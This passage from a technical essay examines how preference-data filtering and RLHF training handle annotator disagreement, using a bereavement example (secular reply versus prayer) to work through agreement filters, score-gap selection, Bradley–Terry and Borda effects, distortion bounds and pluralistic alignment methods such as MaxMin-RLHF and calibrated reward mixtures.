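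Agreement is also a reasonable goal for what HelpSteer2 measures. Its helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so an answer's helpfulness score mostly reflects whether the answer was correct. Coyne would class most of these ratings as evidence about facts, and he accepts agreement as a check on quality for facts. A dataset like this can be an excellent guide to correct answers and still contain little information about what people want when a question has no correct answer.

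### Selecting comparisons by score gap

Other developers start with a large dataset and use models to pick the best part of it. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, select comparisons in which the chosen answer is clearly better according to two different scorers. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small language model on 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO). The change in the probability it gives an answer then serves as a score for that answer.
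2. For every comparison in the full dataset, calculate the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Do this once with the small model and once with an existing reward model.
3. Convert each of these gaps into a number between 0 and 1, treated as the probability that the chosen answer really is better. Combine the two probabilities and keep the comparisons with the highest results.

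If the two probabilities are a and b, the combined probability is ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). Two values of 0.9 give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69, so a comparison needs support from both scorers to rank near the top.

The theoretical argument for this method is that random errors make the gaps between a reward model's scores too small. Suppose 70% of people prefer the secular reply to the bereaved woman, but one voter in five mistakenly picks the reply they like less. The recorded share is then 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Choosing comparisons with large gaps widens the fitted gap again, but the method doesn't ensure that it returns to 0.85.

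Deng and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons, and on versions of it with new answers. They trained chatbots on 6,000 selected comparisons and measured how often their answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. They report that this 10% beat the full dataset by 3 to 8 percentage points, but the gains ranged from 0.2 to 8 points, depending on the model and on whether the win rate was corrected for answer length. For one Llama model, the length-corrected win rate was 12.3% with a random 10% of the data, 17.3% with all of it and 19.5% with the selected 10%. The random 10% did worse than the full dataset, so the selection clearly mattered.

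This result involved very little human judgment. GPT-4 supplied the original UltraFeedback labels, a reward model and a small language model chose which to keep, and another version of GPT-4 judged the chatbots. The experiment shows that 6,000 comparisons can teach a chatbot most of what these models reward, and it would have come out the same even if GPT-4's preferences were unusual. Results differed between two datasets with human labels. Selecting 2,000 comparisons raised the win rate for summaries from 37% to 83%, but on HH the full dataset did slightly better, at 92.0% against 90.3%. GPT-4 was again the judge. With 400 test prompts, the difference on HH could easily be chance.

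If both scorers have learned the majority view on the bereavement item, every vote for the secular reply has a positive gap and every vote for the prayer has a negative one. Deng and colleagues advise excluding all comparisons with negative gaps. This would remove the votes of the 30% who prefer the prayer, because scores based on the majority view don't distinguish a minority preference from a mistake.

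Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite rule. They keep the 10% of comparisons with the smallest gaps, including negative ones, because a model learns most from difficult examples. Chatbots trained on this selection beat those trained on the full data in seven of eight comparisons. Reward models benefited less, and the full data gave a higher RewardBench total on three of the four datasets. This rule would keep votes for the prayer before votes for the secular reply. Two methods with opposite effects on the minority can therefore both do well on chatbot tests, which suggests that those tests are a poor measure of how well a dataset reflects disagreement.

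Small datasets don't always give the best results, either. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on five open datasets and compared them on 14 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. For a Llama model that started with an average of 50.1, training on HelpSteer data raised the average only to 50.4, while TuluDPO, a much larger collection, raised it to 54.0. UltraMix, their own selection from all five datasets, raised it to 56.0. It has 190,000 comparisons, 30% fewer than TuluDPO but 18 times as many as HelpSteer2. The Skywork-Reward-V2 developers also curated a very large collection for their family of reward models.

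To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues dropped every comparison in which a reward model scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. These made up 20% to 30% of comparisons in four of the five datasets. They describe these comparisons as misaligned, and some surely are mistakes, but the same rule would also remove votes for a prayer if the reward model scored the other answer higher.

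Their first filter also changed the mix of topics in the dataset. It kept only examples with high-scoring answers and prompts that a language model had rated "good" or "excellent". Requests for information fell from 49% of TuluDPO to 29% of the new mixture, and reasoning fell from 19% to 6%, while maths rose from 5% to 25%. The researchers noticed because the trained models got worse at following instructions, and they put some of the missing prompts back. A short, distressed message from someone whose father has just died might well get a low quality rating too. If the filter had removed prompts about grief or religion, the 14 benchmarks probably wouldn't have revealed it.

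### What an agreement filter does to a divided item

Filtering by agreement uses people's votes instead of a model's scores, but it can have a similar effect. Suppose a dataset contains many items like the bereavement one, three randomly chosen people judge each, and the developer keeps only items on which all three agree. The chance that all three prefer the secular reply is 0.7³ = 34.3%, and the chance that all three prefer the prayer is 0.3³ = 2.7%. The developer therefore drops 63% of the items, and the secular reply is the preferred one in 34.3 / 37.0 = 93% of the remaining items.

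Requiring three people to agree cubes the odds, which triples the Bradley–Terry score gap from 0.85 to 2.54. In general, requiring k people to agree multiplies the gap by k. The table compares this rule with others, assuming in every row but the first that the developer trains on one verdict per item.

| Rule | Items kept | Share favouring the secular reply | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
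| Keep every vote | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Keep the majority verdict of three | 100% | 78% | 1.29 |
| If three people split, ask two more and keep the three votes that agree | 100% | 84% | 1.64 |
| Keep only items on which all three agree | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |

The third rule is close to what Nvidia did for HelpSteer2. If people who want a prayer rate it 4 for helpfulness and everyone else rates it 1, any split among the first three raters triggers two more ratings. At least three of the five people will then have given the same rating, and only ratings from that majority are kept. The item passes the final filter with no sign that anyone disagreed.

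Nvidia filtered its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), in a similar way. The dataset contains more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, an unusually broad pool. Three to five people judged each item on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Nvidia again kept the three votes that agreed most. It dropped items on which those three differed by more than 2 points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. It then averaged the three votes and rounded the result. When it trained reward models, it left out items that rounded to zero.

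Together, these rules remove every item on which the three remaining votes favour different answers. Two opposing votes can be within 2 points of each other only if one is −1 and the other is 1. Three votes that mix these values average a third or minus a third, which rounds to zero. Every comparison used to train the reward models therefore has three votes for the same answer, although up to two dissenting votes may have been removed earlier. This filtering is sensible for judging which of two programs works, but it leaves almost no data for learning about disagreement across 77 countries.

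The harm from removing annotators who often disagree with others depends on the mix of items. In the version of the bereavement case where 20% of the population is devout, a devout annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on this item only 34% of the time, compared with 64% for everyone else and 50% for someone who flips a coin. In a dataset of only such items, the filter would remove devout annotators before careless ones. The secular share would rise to 85%, the same as if the vendor had hired no devout annotators.

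Now suppose that only one item in ten is like this, and that careful annotators agree 80% of the time on the rest. Overall agreement would be 75% for devout annotators and 78% for the others, while the coin-flipper's would still be 50%. A developer could then remove careless annotators and keep devout ones by setting the cut-off at 65%. Filtering annotators is therefore much safer on a dataset of general quality questions than on one collected to study values.

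### Whether benchmarks could reveal the loss

None of this can lower a developer's RewardBench score, because the benchmark counts only correct picks. A model that predicts 93% support for the secular reply makes the same pick as one that predicts 70%. Most of the benchmark's items also concern questions with a defensible right answer, such as whether some code works or whether a chatbot should refuse a dangerous request.

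RewardBench has other weaknesses, which Nvidia's researchers acknowledged within a year of topping it. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues write that it is no longer relevant for the best reward models, some of which had passed 95%, and that a model could exploit superficial clues in some of the maths items, where right and wrong answers were formatted differently. They switched to two harder benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, on which their models scored 82.4% and 73.7%, about 10 points above the previous best reward models. The models evidently learned a great deal from HelpSteer3's filtered data. But RM-Bench covers chat, safety, maths and code, so we can learn little from its scores about disagreements over values.

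Results differ on older test sets built from people's actual choices. On a group of these called Prior Sets, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the one trained on HH. Wang and colleagues left Prior Sets out of their headline figure partly because some of its items come from HH, which gives the HH-trained model an advantage.

Their other reason is less convincing. They note that models often can't exceed 70% accuracy on these test sets, even after training on matching data, and attribute this to annotation errors, but divided opinion could equally explain it. If 70% of people prefer the secular reply, even a perfect reward model can predict only 70% of individual choices on that item. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the annotations are wrong or people disagree.

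*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a small test of how well reward models trained on heavily curated data predict personal choices. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT questions, one of which drew on stored information about them. On 291 comparisons with a clear preference, Skywork-Reward-V2 models predicted the participant's choice 58.8% of the time on average, even when given the stored information. A simple model trained on other participants' choices was right 72.8% of the time. This shows that a very large curated dataset doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of what particular people want. It doesn't show that Skywork's curation removed anything, because judging the use of personal information is an unusual task.

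These selection methods have mainly been tested on benchmarks with one preferred answer per prompt or by verdicts from a language model. Neither test shows whether a reward model trained on filtered data predicts religious people's choices as well as everyone else's. A direct test would start from a dataset that records who made each judgement, such as PRISM or Community Alignment. Researchers would train one reward model on a filtered subset and another on a random subset of the same size, then measure how well each predicts new, unfiltered choices by different groups. Besides counting correct predictions, they should compare the predicted share of each group that prefers an answer with the actual share.

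### The case that disagreement is mostly noise

Defenders of filtering can reply that much disagreement has nothing to do with values, and HelpSteer2 supports them. Nvidia measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the researchers clarified the instructions, kept the three closest ratings and had the vendor check the work. Some of the early confusion was about questions that don't involve values, such as whether a coherence rating should take account of earlier turns in the conversation, and settling them improves the data.

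The final figure of 0.79, calculated after Nvidia dropped the samples with the most disagreement, is much weaker evidence. A filter that selects for agreement raises measured agreement whatever caused the disagreement. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three will always match, and a developer who keeps those three will record perfect agreement. The kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 has the same problem.

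Ghafouri and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that some votes are noise. They distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes (answers from people who have no opinion) and from preferences formed on the spot. In PRISM, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The first participant probably had no preference to report. The second may have been weighing two real considerations, since the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

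Wording can also have a large effect on ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the researchers found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 281 cases, one person rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another, a gap that is hard to attribute to a difference in values.

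But the filter that flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts used a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of their ratings. The half of annotators who varied less by this measure gave ratings 13 points higher on average. To see how this difference affects verdicts, the researchers simulated small projects in which five annotators judged each prompt and the majority decided whether it was harmful.

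The 13 points are the difference between the two halves. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, which is still a large change and always in the same direction. Random carelessness would normally pull ratings towards the middle of a person's scale, but this filter makes the dataset stricter.

There are two plausible explanations. Careless people may happen to give lower ratings, in which case the filter corrects a bias. Or the filter may remove people who draw finer distinctions. Someone who considers every prompt about self-harm dangerous will rate them all similarly, while someone who distinguishes a worried parent from a person looking for a method will give more varied ratings. The second person may be permissive and have entirely consistent reasons.

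Ghafouri and colleagues found that none of the traits they examined among 97 of these annotators, including politics and the importance of religion, usefully predicted inconsistency. Dropping inconsistent people would therefore not have disproportionately excluded religious people. But demographic traits are generally poor predictors of values, so a filter can shift the balance of opinion while barely changing the demographic mix. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering on consistency produces better reward models.

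### Asking the same person twice

A developer can separate noise from differences in values by showing some annotators the same item again. Two people who disagree might have different values, or one of them might have made a mistake. If each repeats their original answer days later, a mistake is much less likely.

Retests of this kind are rare in preference data. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. With so few people, the true average could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Some of the changed choices may also have been ties rather than reversals, because participants could answer "about the same". In response to these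 results, the researchers evaluated their models using only the clear preferences, which makes the test less noisy but leaves out the mild ones.

A short calculation shows what such a figure implies. Suppose each person has some fixed probability q of choosing the secular reply whenever she sees the item. She will change her answer between two occasions with probability 2q(1 − q). If the average of q across the population is p, two randomly chosen people will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Comparing the two gives the share of the variance in choices that comes from stable differences between people:

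stable share = 1 − (chance that a person disagrees with herself) / (chance that two people disagree)

This is the intraclass correlation for repeated judgements of one item. With a 70/30 split, two people disagree 42% of the time.

| How often people repeat their choice | Stable share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 58% | 0% |
| 68% | 24% |
| 76% | 43% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 100% | 100% |

In the top row, everyone has the same 70% chance of choosing the secular reply, so there are no differences between people to preserve. In the bottom row, every disagreement is stable, so an agreement filter removes only real differences. The 76% row matches the bereavement case if devoutness is the only stable difference between people. At 68%, the rate in the small retest, about three-quarters of the variance would be noise. But the retest participants were judging the use of personal information, and people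 might be much more consistent about whether they want a chatbot to offer a prayer.

Even when much of the disagreement is noise, deleting it isn't the only option. Suppose everyone does have a definite preference but records the wrong choice with probability e, independently each time. She will then repeat her choice with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), which is 68% when e is 20%. If the recorded secular share is 62%, the developer can work back to the true share:

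true share = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 70%

This recovers the right answer without removing anyone. If the developer instead kept only items on which three people agreed, the secular share would be 81%, which more than corrects for the noise. However, dividing by 0.60 makes the margin of error 1.67 times as wide, and the formula requires a good estimate of e. If one group is more careless than another, each needs its own estimate.

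The necessary repeats add little work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people are less likely to remember their answers. To judge an individual's consistency, they recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is impossible when 1,000 annotators make only 10 judgements each, and even 20 repeats would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time. But if each of the 1,000 annotators repeated one item, the developer could estimate average consistency to within about 3 points, which would be enough to correct the overall shares but not to decide which annotators to drop.

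Some repeats should be on the divisive items, because consistency on a greeting or a maths problem is weak evidence of consistency on grief. Retest results can also be misleading. An annotator who always picks the longer reply without reading either will pass every retest if the items don't change. One who is torn between the prayer and the secular reply may fail despite thinking carefully both times. Swapping the order of the answers, or shortening the longer one, would help expose the first annotator, and a brief written reason would help identify the second.

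The fourth premise is therefore sound for questions with checkable answers, where HelpSteer2 shows how much a small filtered dataset can achieve. With the agreement and score filters in common use, it fails when people disagree about an item because of their values, since those filters treat a minority view the same way as a mistake. A developer could apply agreement filters to maths, code and factual questions, and on the remaining items keep every vote except those from annotators who fail checks unrelated to their opinions. Storing the discarded votes would take little space and would let someone later check whose they were.

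## What a single reward model keeps of a divided sample

The fifth premise is that the reward model preserves the differences in the sample. To test this premise alone, suppose that everything before training went perfectly: a large random sample judged the bereavement item, 70% chose the secular reply, and the developer kept every vote. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry score gap between the two replies is then log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, and anyone who knows the gap can calculate the split. The premise therefore holds for a single pair of answers, but problems arise when the developer uses the scores to train a chatbot.

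### From a 70% majority to a 99.98% chatbot

The final phase of training maximises the average score minus β times the distance from the starting model. Suppose the chatbot can give only these two replies and the starting model gives each half the time. If q is how often the trained chatbot gives the secular reply, the algorithm maximises

q × gap − β × [q log(2q) + (1 − q) log(2(1 − q))]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

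log(q / (1 − q)) = gap / β

With β = 1, the chatbot gives the secular reply 70% of the time, as often as people chose it. With β = 0.1, the log-odds are ten times as large, so the chatbot gives the secular reply 99.98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same rule and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

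| Split in the data | Score gap | Majority reply at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 85/15 | 1.73 | 85% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A proportional dataset can therefore produce a nearly uniform chatbot. On this item, a developer with a perfect sample would get almost the same chatbot as one whose vendor had no devout annotators and whose data split 85/15. Good sampling matters much more when opinion is almost evenly divided. If the true split is 51/49 and chance reverses it in the sample, a chatbot trained with β = 0.01 gives the less popular reply 98% of the time.

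The starting model also matters. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that even β = 1 reproduces people's preferences only if the starting model favours neither answer. If it offers a prayer 4% of the time, roughly the rate at which models wrote traditional answers in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trained chatbot will offer one less than 2% of the time at β = 1. If the starting model never offers one, training under this objective will not change that. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from real models and found that the starting model often favoured one almost completely, perhaps because longer answers have much lower probabilities.

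These figures describe where training would end if it ran to completion. Developers often stop early, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Two repairs need no extra data. The usual penalty both keeps the chatbot close to the starting model and keeps its answers varied, and the first repair, from Slocum and colleagues, gives these two effects separate weights. With a weight of 1 on variety and a neutral starting model, the chatbot reproduces the 70/30 split. In their experiments, though, quality fell as they moved towards full proportionality, and an intermediate setting worked best.

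Xiao and colleagues changed the penalty to make the chatbot's probabilities match the reward model's. Their first version made one small model produce gibberish, so they applied the change only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch by 29% for one model and 41% for another. But restricting the change to likely answers could exclude the prayer again. Matching the reward model also can't restore anything that model has already lost.

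### Votes without strength of feeling

When there are more than two answers, the reward model itself loses information, because an unrestricted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda score, the average rate at which each one beats the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds whenever the data contain hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. For example, an annotator's religion is hidden context unless the prompt mentions it.

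Suppose a third reply to the bereaved woman offers secular comfort and then asks whether she would like a prayer. The table shows how much two groups value each reply, from 0 to 10. Everyone chooses the reply they value more, and all pairs appear equally often.

| Reply | Value to 70% of people | Value to the other 30% | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 8 | 0 | 5.6 | 70% |
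| Secular, with the offer of a prayer | 7 | 8 | 7.3 | 50% |
| Prayer | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 30% |

The reward model gives the highest score to the reply with the lowest average value. It scores the secular reply 0.58 higher than the one with the offer, so at β = 0.1 a chatbot with a neutral starting model gives the secular reply 99.7% of the time. The majority's slight preference for leaving out the offer outweighs the minority's strong preference for including it.

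Better training can't fix this, because the choices don't contain the missing information. If the 30% valued the three replies at 8, 9 and 10 instead of 0, 8 and 10, they would make exactly the same choices, but the secular reply would have the highest average value, 8.0. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. They also show that the Borda ranking is correct when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer. That condition is plausible for small differences in taste, but not for disagreements about prayer.

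Ignoring strength of feeling isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking annotators how strongly they feel would also give them a reason to exaggerate, although Borda scoring already gives them a reason to misreport their choices.

### How much average value training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large this loss can be. They define distortion as the best average value a chatbot could provide, divided by the average value the trained chatbot provides. A chatbot that always gave the secular reply in the example above would have a distortion of 7.3 / 5.6 = 1.3.

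Their analysis assumes that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s × (value of A − value of B))

where s is the same for everyone and measures how decisively people choose. The developer has unlimited comparisons from randomly drawn people, so none of the loss comes from having too little data. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

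(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

Nash learning, which trains a chatbot to do well in direct comparisons with any other chatbot rather than to maximise a score, achieves exactly this bound. RLHF and DPO have equal distortion in this analysis, and it is at most the square of the bound if nothing ties the chatbot to its starting model.

| s | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
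|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more decisive, because someone who always picks her favourite answer reveals nothing about how much she cares, whereas hesitating between two answers would show that the difference is small to her.

When the chatbot has to stay close to its starting model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which one popular answer appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the starting model almost never gives it, so in practice the chatbot must choose between two other answers. Most people mildly like one of them, and a tiny minority loves the other. The minority's favourite beats the popular answer slightly more often than the majority's does, so it gets the higher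 score and the chatbot gives it almost every time. Real datasets can have a similar mismatch if the developer collects answers from many models and then trains only one.

All these bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't predict how much value a typical chatbot loses. A method with low distortion can also still erase disagreement. With only two replies and no penalty, for example, Nash learning would give the secular one every time. The lower bound for all methods applies only when each person makes a single comparison. With two or more linked comparisons per person, a method might do better by using information about which preferences go together, although the bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning.

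### Separate rewards for separate groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the point of view of one group instead of the average. They assume that the population consists of a fixed number of groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward, and that scores are weighted sums of a language model's features. With unlimited data, a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. They then prove that, compared with a chatbot trained for the group alone, the group loses at least

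constant × ε × (1 − group's share of the population) / β²

where ε measures how much more distinctive the group's preferences are than those of the other groups.

This impossibility result is weaker than its name suggests. It proves that a distinctive group must lose something, but how much depends on a constant that developers don't normally know. The group's size has little effect on the bound, which is only 1.4 times as high for a group of 2% as for a group of 30%.

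The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' annotations.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Once the majority was twice as large as the minority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. Simulated annotators tend to exaggerate differences between groups, so a reward model might predict a real minority's choices somewhat better.

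The proposed remedy has two parts. The first sorts annotators into groups from their choices alone. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts all of that person's choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps. With 60 simulated annotators, this put everyone in the right group by the fourth round. The second part trains one chatbot, at each step improving it for whichever group is worst off.

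The fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained equally on both groups, because the annotators in this test were evenly split. Across three pairs of groups, the new method raised win rates by about 1 to 2 points for one group and 2 to 8 points for the other. With only 50 test prompts, most of these gains could be due to chance.

In the example above, a rule that helps the worst-off group would select the reply that offers a prayer, since neither group values it below 7. But the rule ignores group size, so it would select the same reply if only 2% of people wanted a prayer. A developer who divided the population differently could also get a different chatbot from the same data.

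### What the other remedies need from the data

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose the winning answer, such as 0.70, rather than just which answer won. Training on it gives the same score gap, 0.85, as training on every vote separately. Soft labels therefore help only developers who would otherwise keep just the majority verdict, a common practice. Soft labels require several judgements per item, and each label has to stay with its own item because it isn't enough to know how much people disagree in general. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 100,000 comparisons with model-generated soft labels. The average score gap was 90% of its size under ordinary labels, and it fell to 82% when they shuffled the soft labels between items.

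*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a Llama model to supply ten judgements on each item, because collecting several human judgements per item was too expensive. On test items with several acceptable answers, this raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of public opinion from 0.57 to 0.63. The gain is modest, and the judgements have all the weaknesses of simulated respondents.

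A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on Anthropic's HH data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on both kinds of judgement, compared with 11% and 23% when trained on each kind alone. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range reduced how often the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 25% to 13%, but lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. This method works with ordinary comparisons and doesn't need the annotators' identities. A developer can use it to detect that people disagree about prayer, but not to find out which people want a prayer.

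MixDPO, Imai and colleagues' method, also works without annotators' identities. It assumes that preferences vary in strength and learns how much they vary. It improved overall performance by 11.2 points on a small model, and on PRISM it raised the equally weighted average across subgroups. But it still has only one ranking of the answers, so it treats the 30% who chose the prayer as people who weakly preferred the secular reply but happened to choose the prayer.

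In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train several reward models, each with its own ranking. They choose the models and their weights so that, on every item, the weighted share of models that rank an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. On the bereavement item, models with 70% of the weight would rank the secular reply higher, and the rest would rank the prayer higher. The developer trains a chatbot on each reward model and can then show users several answers, let them pick a chatbot, or pick one at random in proportion to its reward model's weight.

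On four datasets, two to four reward models together matched the vote shares better than any single model that only picks a winner could. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would also match them if it predicted 70% where 70% of voters preferred a response. The comparison therefore matters mainly because chatbot training turns that 70% into a near-certainty.

The method needs more than one judgement on every item, and the four datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 per item. With four judgements, the recorded share on a 70/30 item is typically off by 23 percentage points. The method also ignores who made each judgement, so infinitely many populations could have produced the same shares, as Halpern and colleagues note. A developer couldn't tell whether the people who lose on prayer also lose on euthanasia.

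Stronger guarantees are possible when the data records which groups each person belongs to. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a chatbot that gives different answers to different users, and prove that every listed group gets the best possible distortion guarantee at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.12 for serving coffees at random. The two methods that learned one policy for everyone did worse than random serving on this measure, with averages of 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.25 for a version of their own method that ignored groups.

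The guarantee itself needs far more data. For one prompt with four answers and six groups, it takes nearly a million comparisons to be 95% confident that no alternative would beat the chatbot in more than 55% of comparisons within a group that makes up 20% of the population. If the group makes up 2%, it takes nearly ten million. The coffee test suggests that much less data may be enough in practice. But the developer must know which groups its users belong to, and many people would rather not tell a chatbot their religion.

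Knowing which group a user belongs to can help a lot. In the version of the bereavement case where 20% of people are devout, a chatbot that offers a prayer to the devout and secular comfort to everyone else gives 86% of users the reply they prefer, compared with 70% for one that always gives the secular reply. Full personalisation tailors replies to each individual and needs judgements from each user, though in *PRISM-X* it added little to training on pooled ratings.

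| Method | What the data must contain |
|---|---|
| Changed penalty, distributional rewards, MixDPO | Ordinary comparisons |
| Soft labels, calibrated mixtures | Several judgements per item |
| Sorting annotators into groups | Several judgements per person, linked, on items that divide the groups |
| Guarantees for known groups | Group membership of annotators and users, with enough people in the smallest group |
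| Personalisation | Judgements from each user |

A dataset large enough for one reward model can easily be too small for the methods in the lower rows. Suppose the developer's 10,000 comparisons come from 1,000 people who made 10 each. A separate reward model for the devout would have 2,000 comparisons, and one for a 2% group would have 200. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the small group's model would have about seven times the error of one trained on the whole dataset.

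Sorting people into groups by their choices would be hard too. If 62% of one group and 38% of another prefer a certain kind of answer, sorting a person by 11 relevant judgements would be right only 80% of the time. Each person makes only 10 judgements, and most of those would be about something else.

### The case for a single reward

Many items do have a better answer. Suppose 80% of annotators choose the correct drug dose and 20% choose the wrong one by mistake. A chatbot that reproduced this split would recommend the wrong dose one time in five, while one trained with β = 0.1 would recommend it about one time in a million. Slocum and colleagues accept that exaggerating the majority is useful when disagreement is only noise, because it works like a majority vote. Padmakumar and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model tracked estimated public opinion much better on questions with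 one correct answer (a correlation of 0.80) than on the others (0.57).

Even on questions of value, proportional answers can serve users poorly. If 70% of bereaved users prefer a secular reply and 30% prefer a prayer, a chatbot that gives replies at random in those proportions would match 58% of users with the reply they prefer (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always giving the secular reply would match 70%. Reproducing the split makes more sense when someone asks what people think, or when users see several answers, than when a grieving person wants a single reply.

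A single reward model can also score answers differently for different people if the prompt contains the relevant facts. If the woman mentions her church, the reward model can learn to score the prayer higher for her. For this, the dataset only needs enough items in which users say such things about themselves.

Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. A public chatbot can't have one policy on helping with weapons for cautious users and another for permissive ones. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population on highly contested subjects. If annotators have authority over the chatbot's behaviour, they are choosing a common rule, and a minority that loses a fair vote hasn't necessarily been wronged.

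The fifth premise therefore holds for the split on a single pair of answers but not for most other differences in the sample, including how strongly people feel and which people disagree. A small dataset can still support a good common policy, but the developer should check what happened to the disagreements. For each item that many annotators judged, it could query the finished chatbot 100 times and compare the replies with the annotators' votes. If the chatbot always gives one side's answer, someone should decide whether that was intended.
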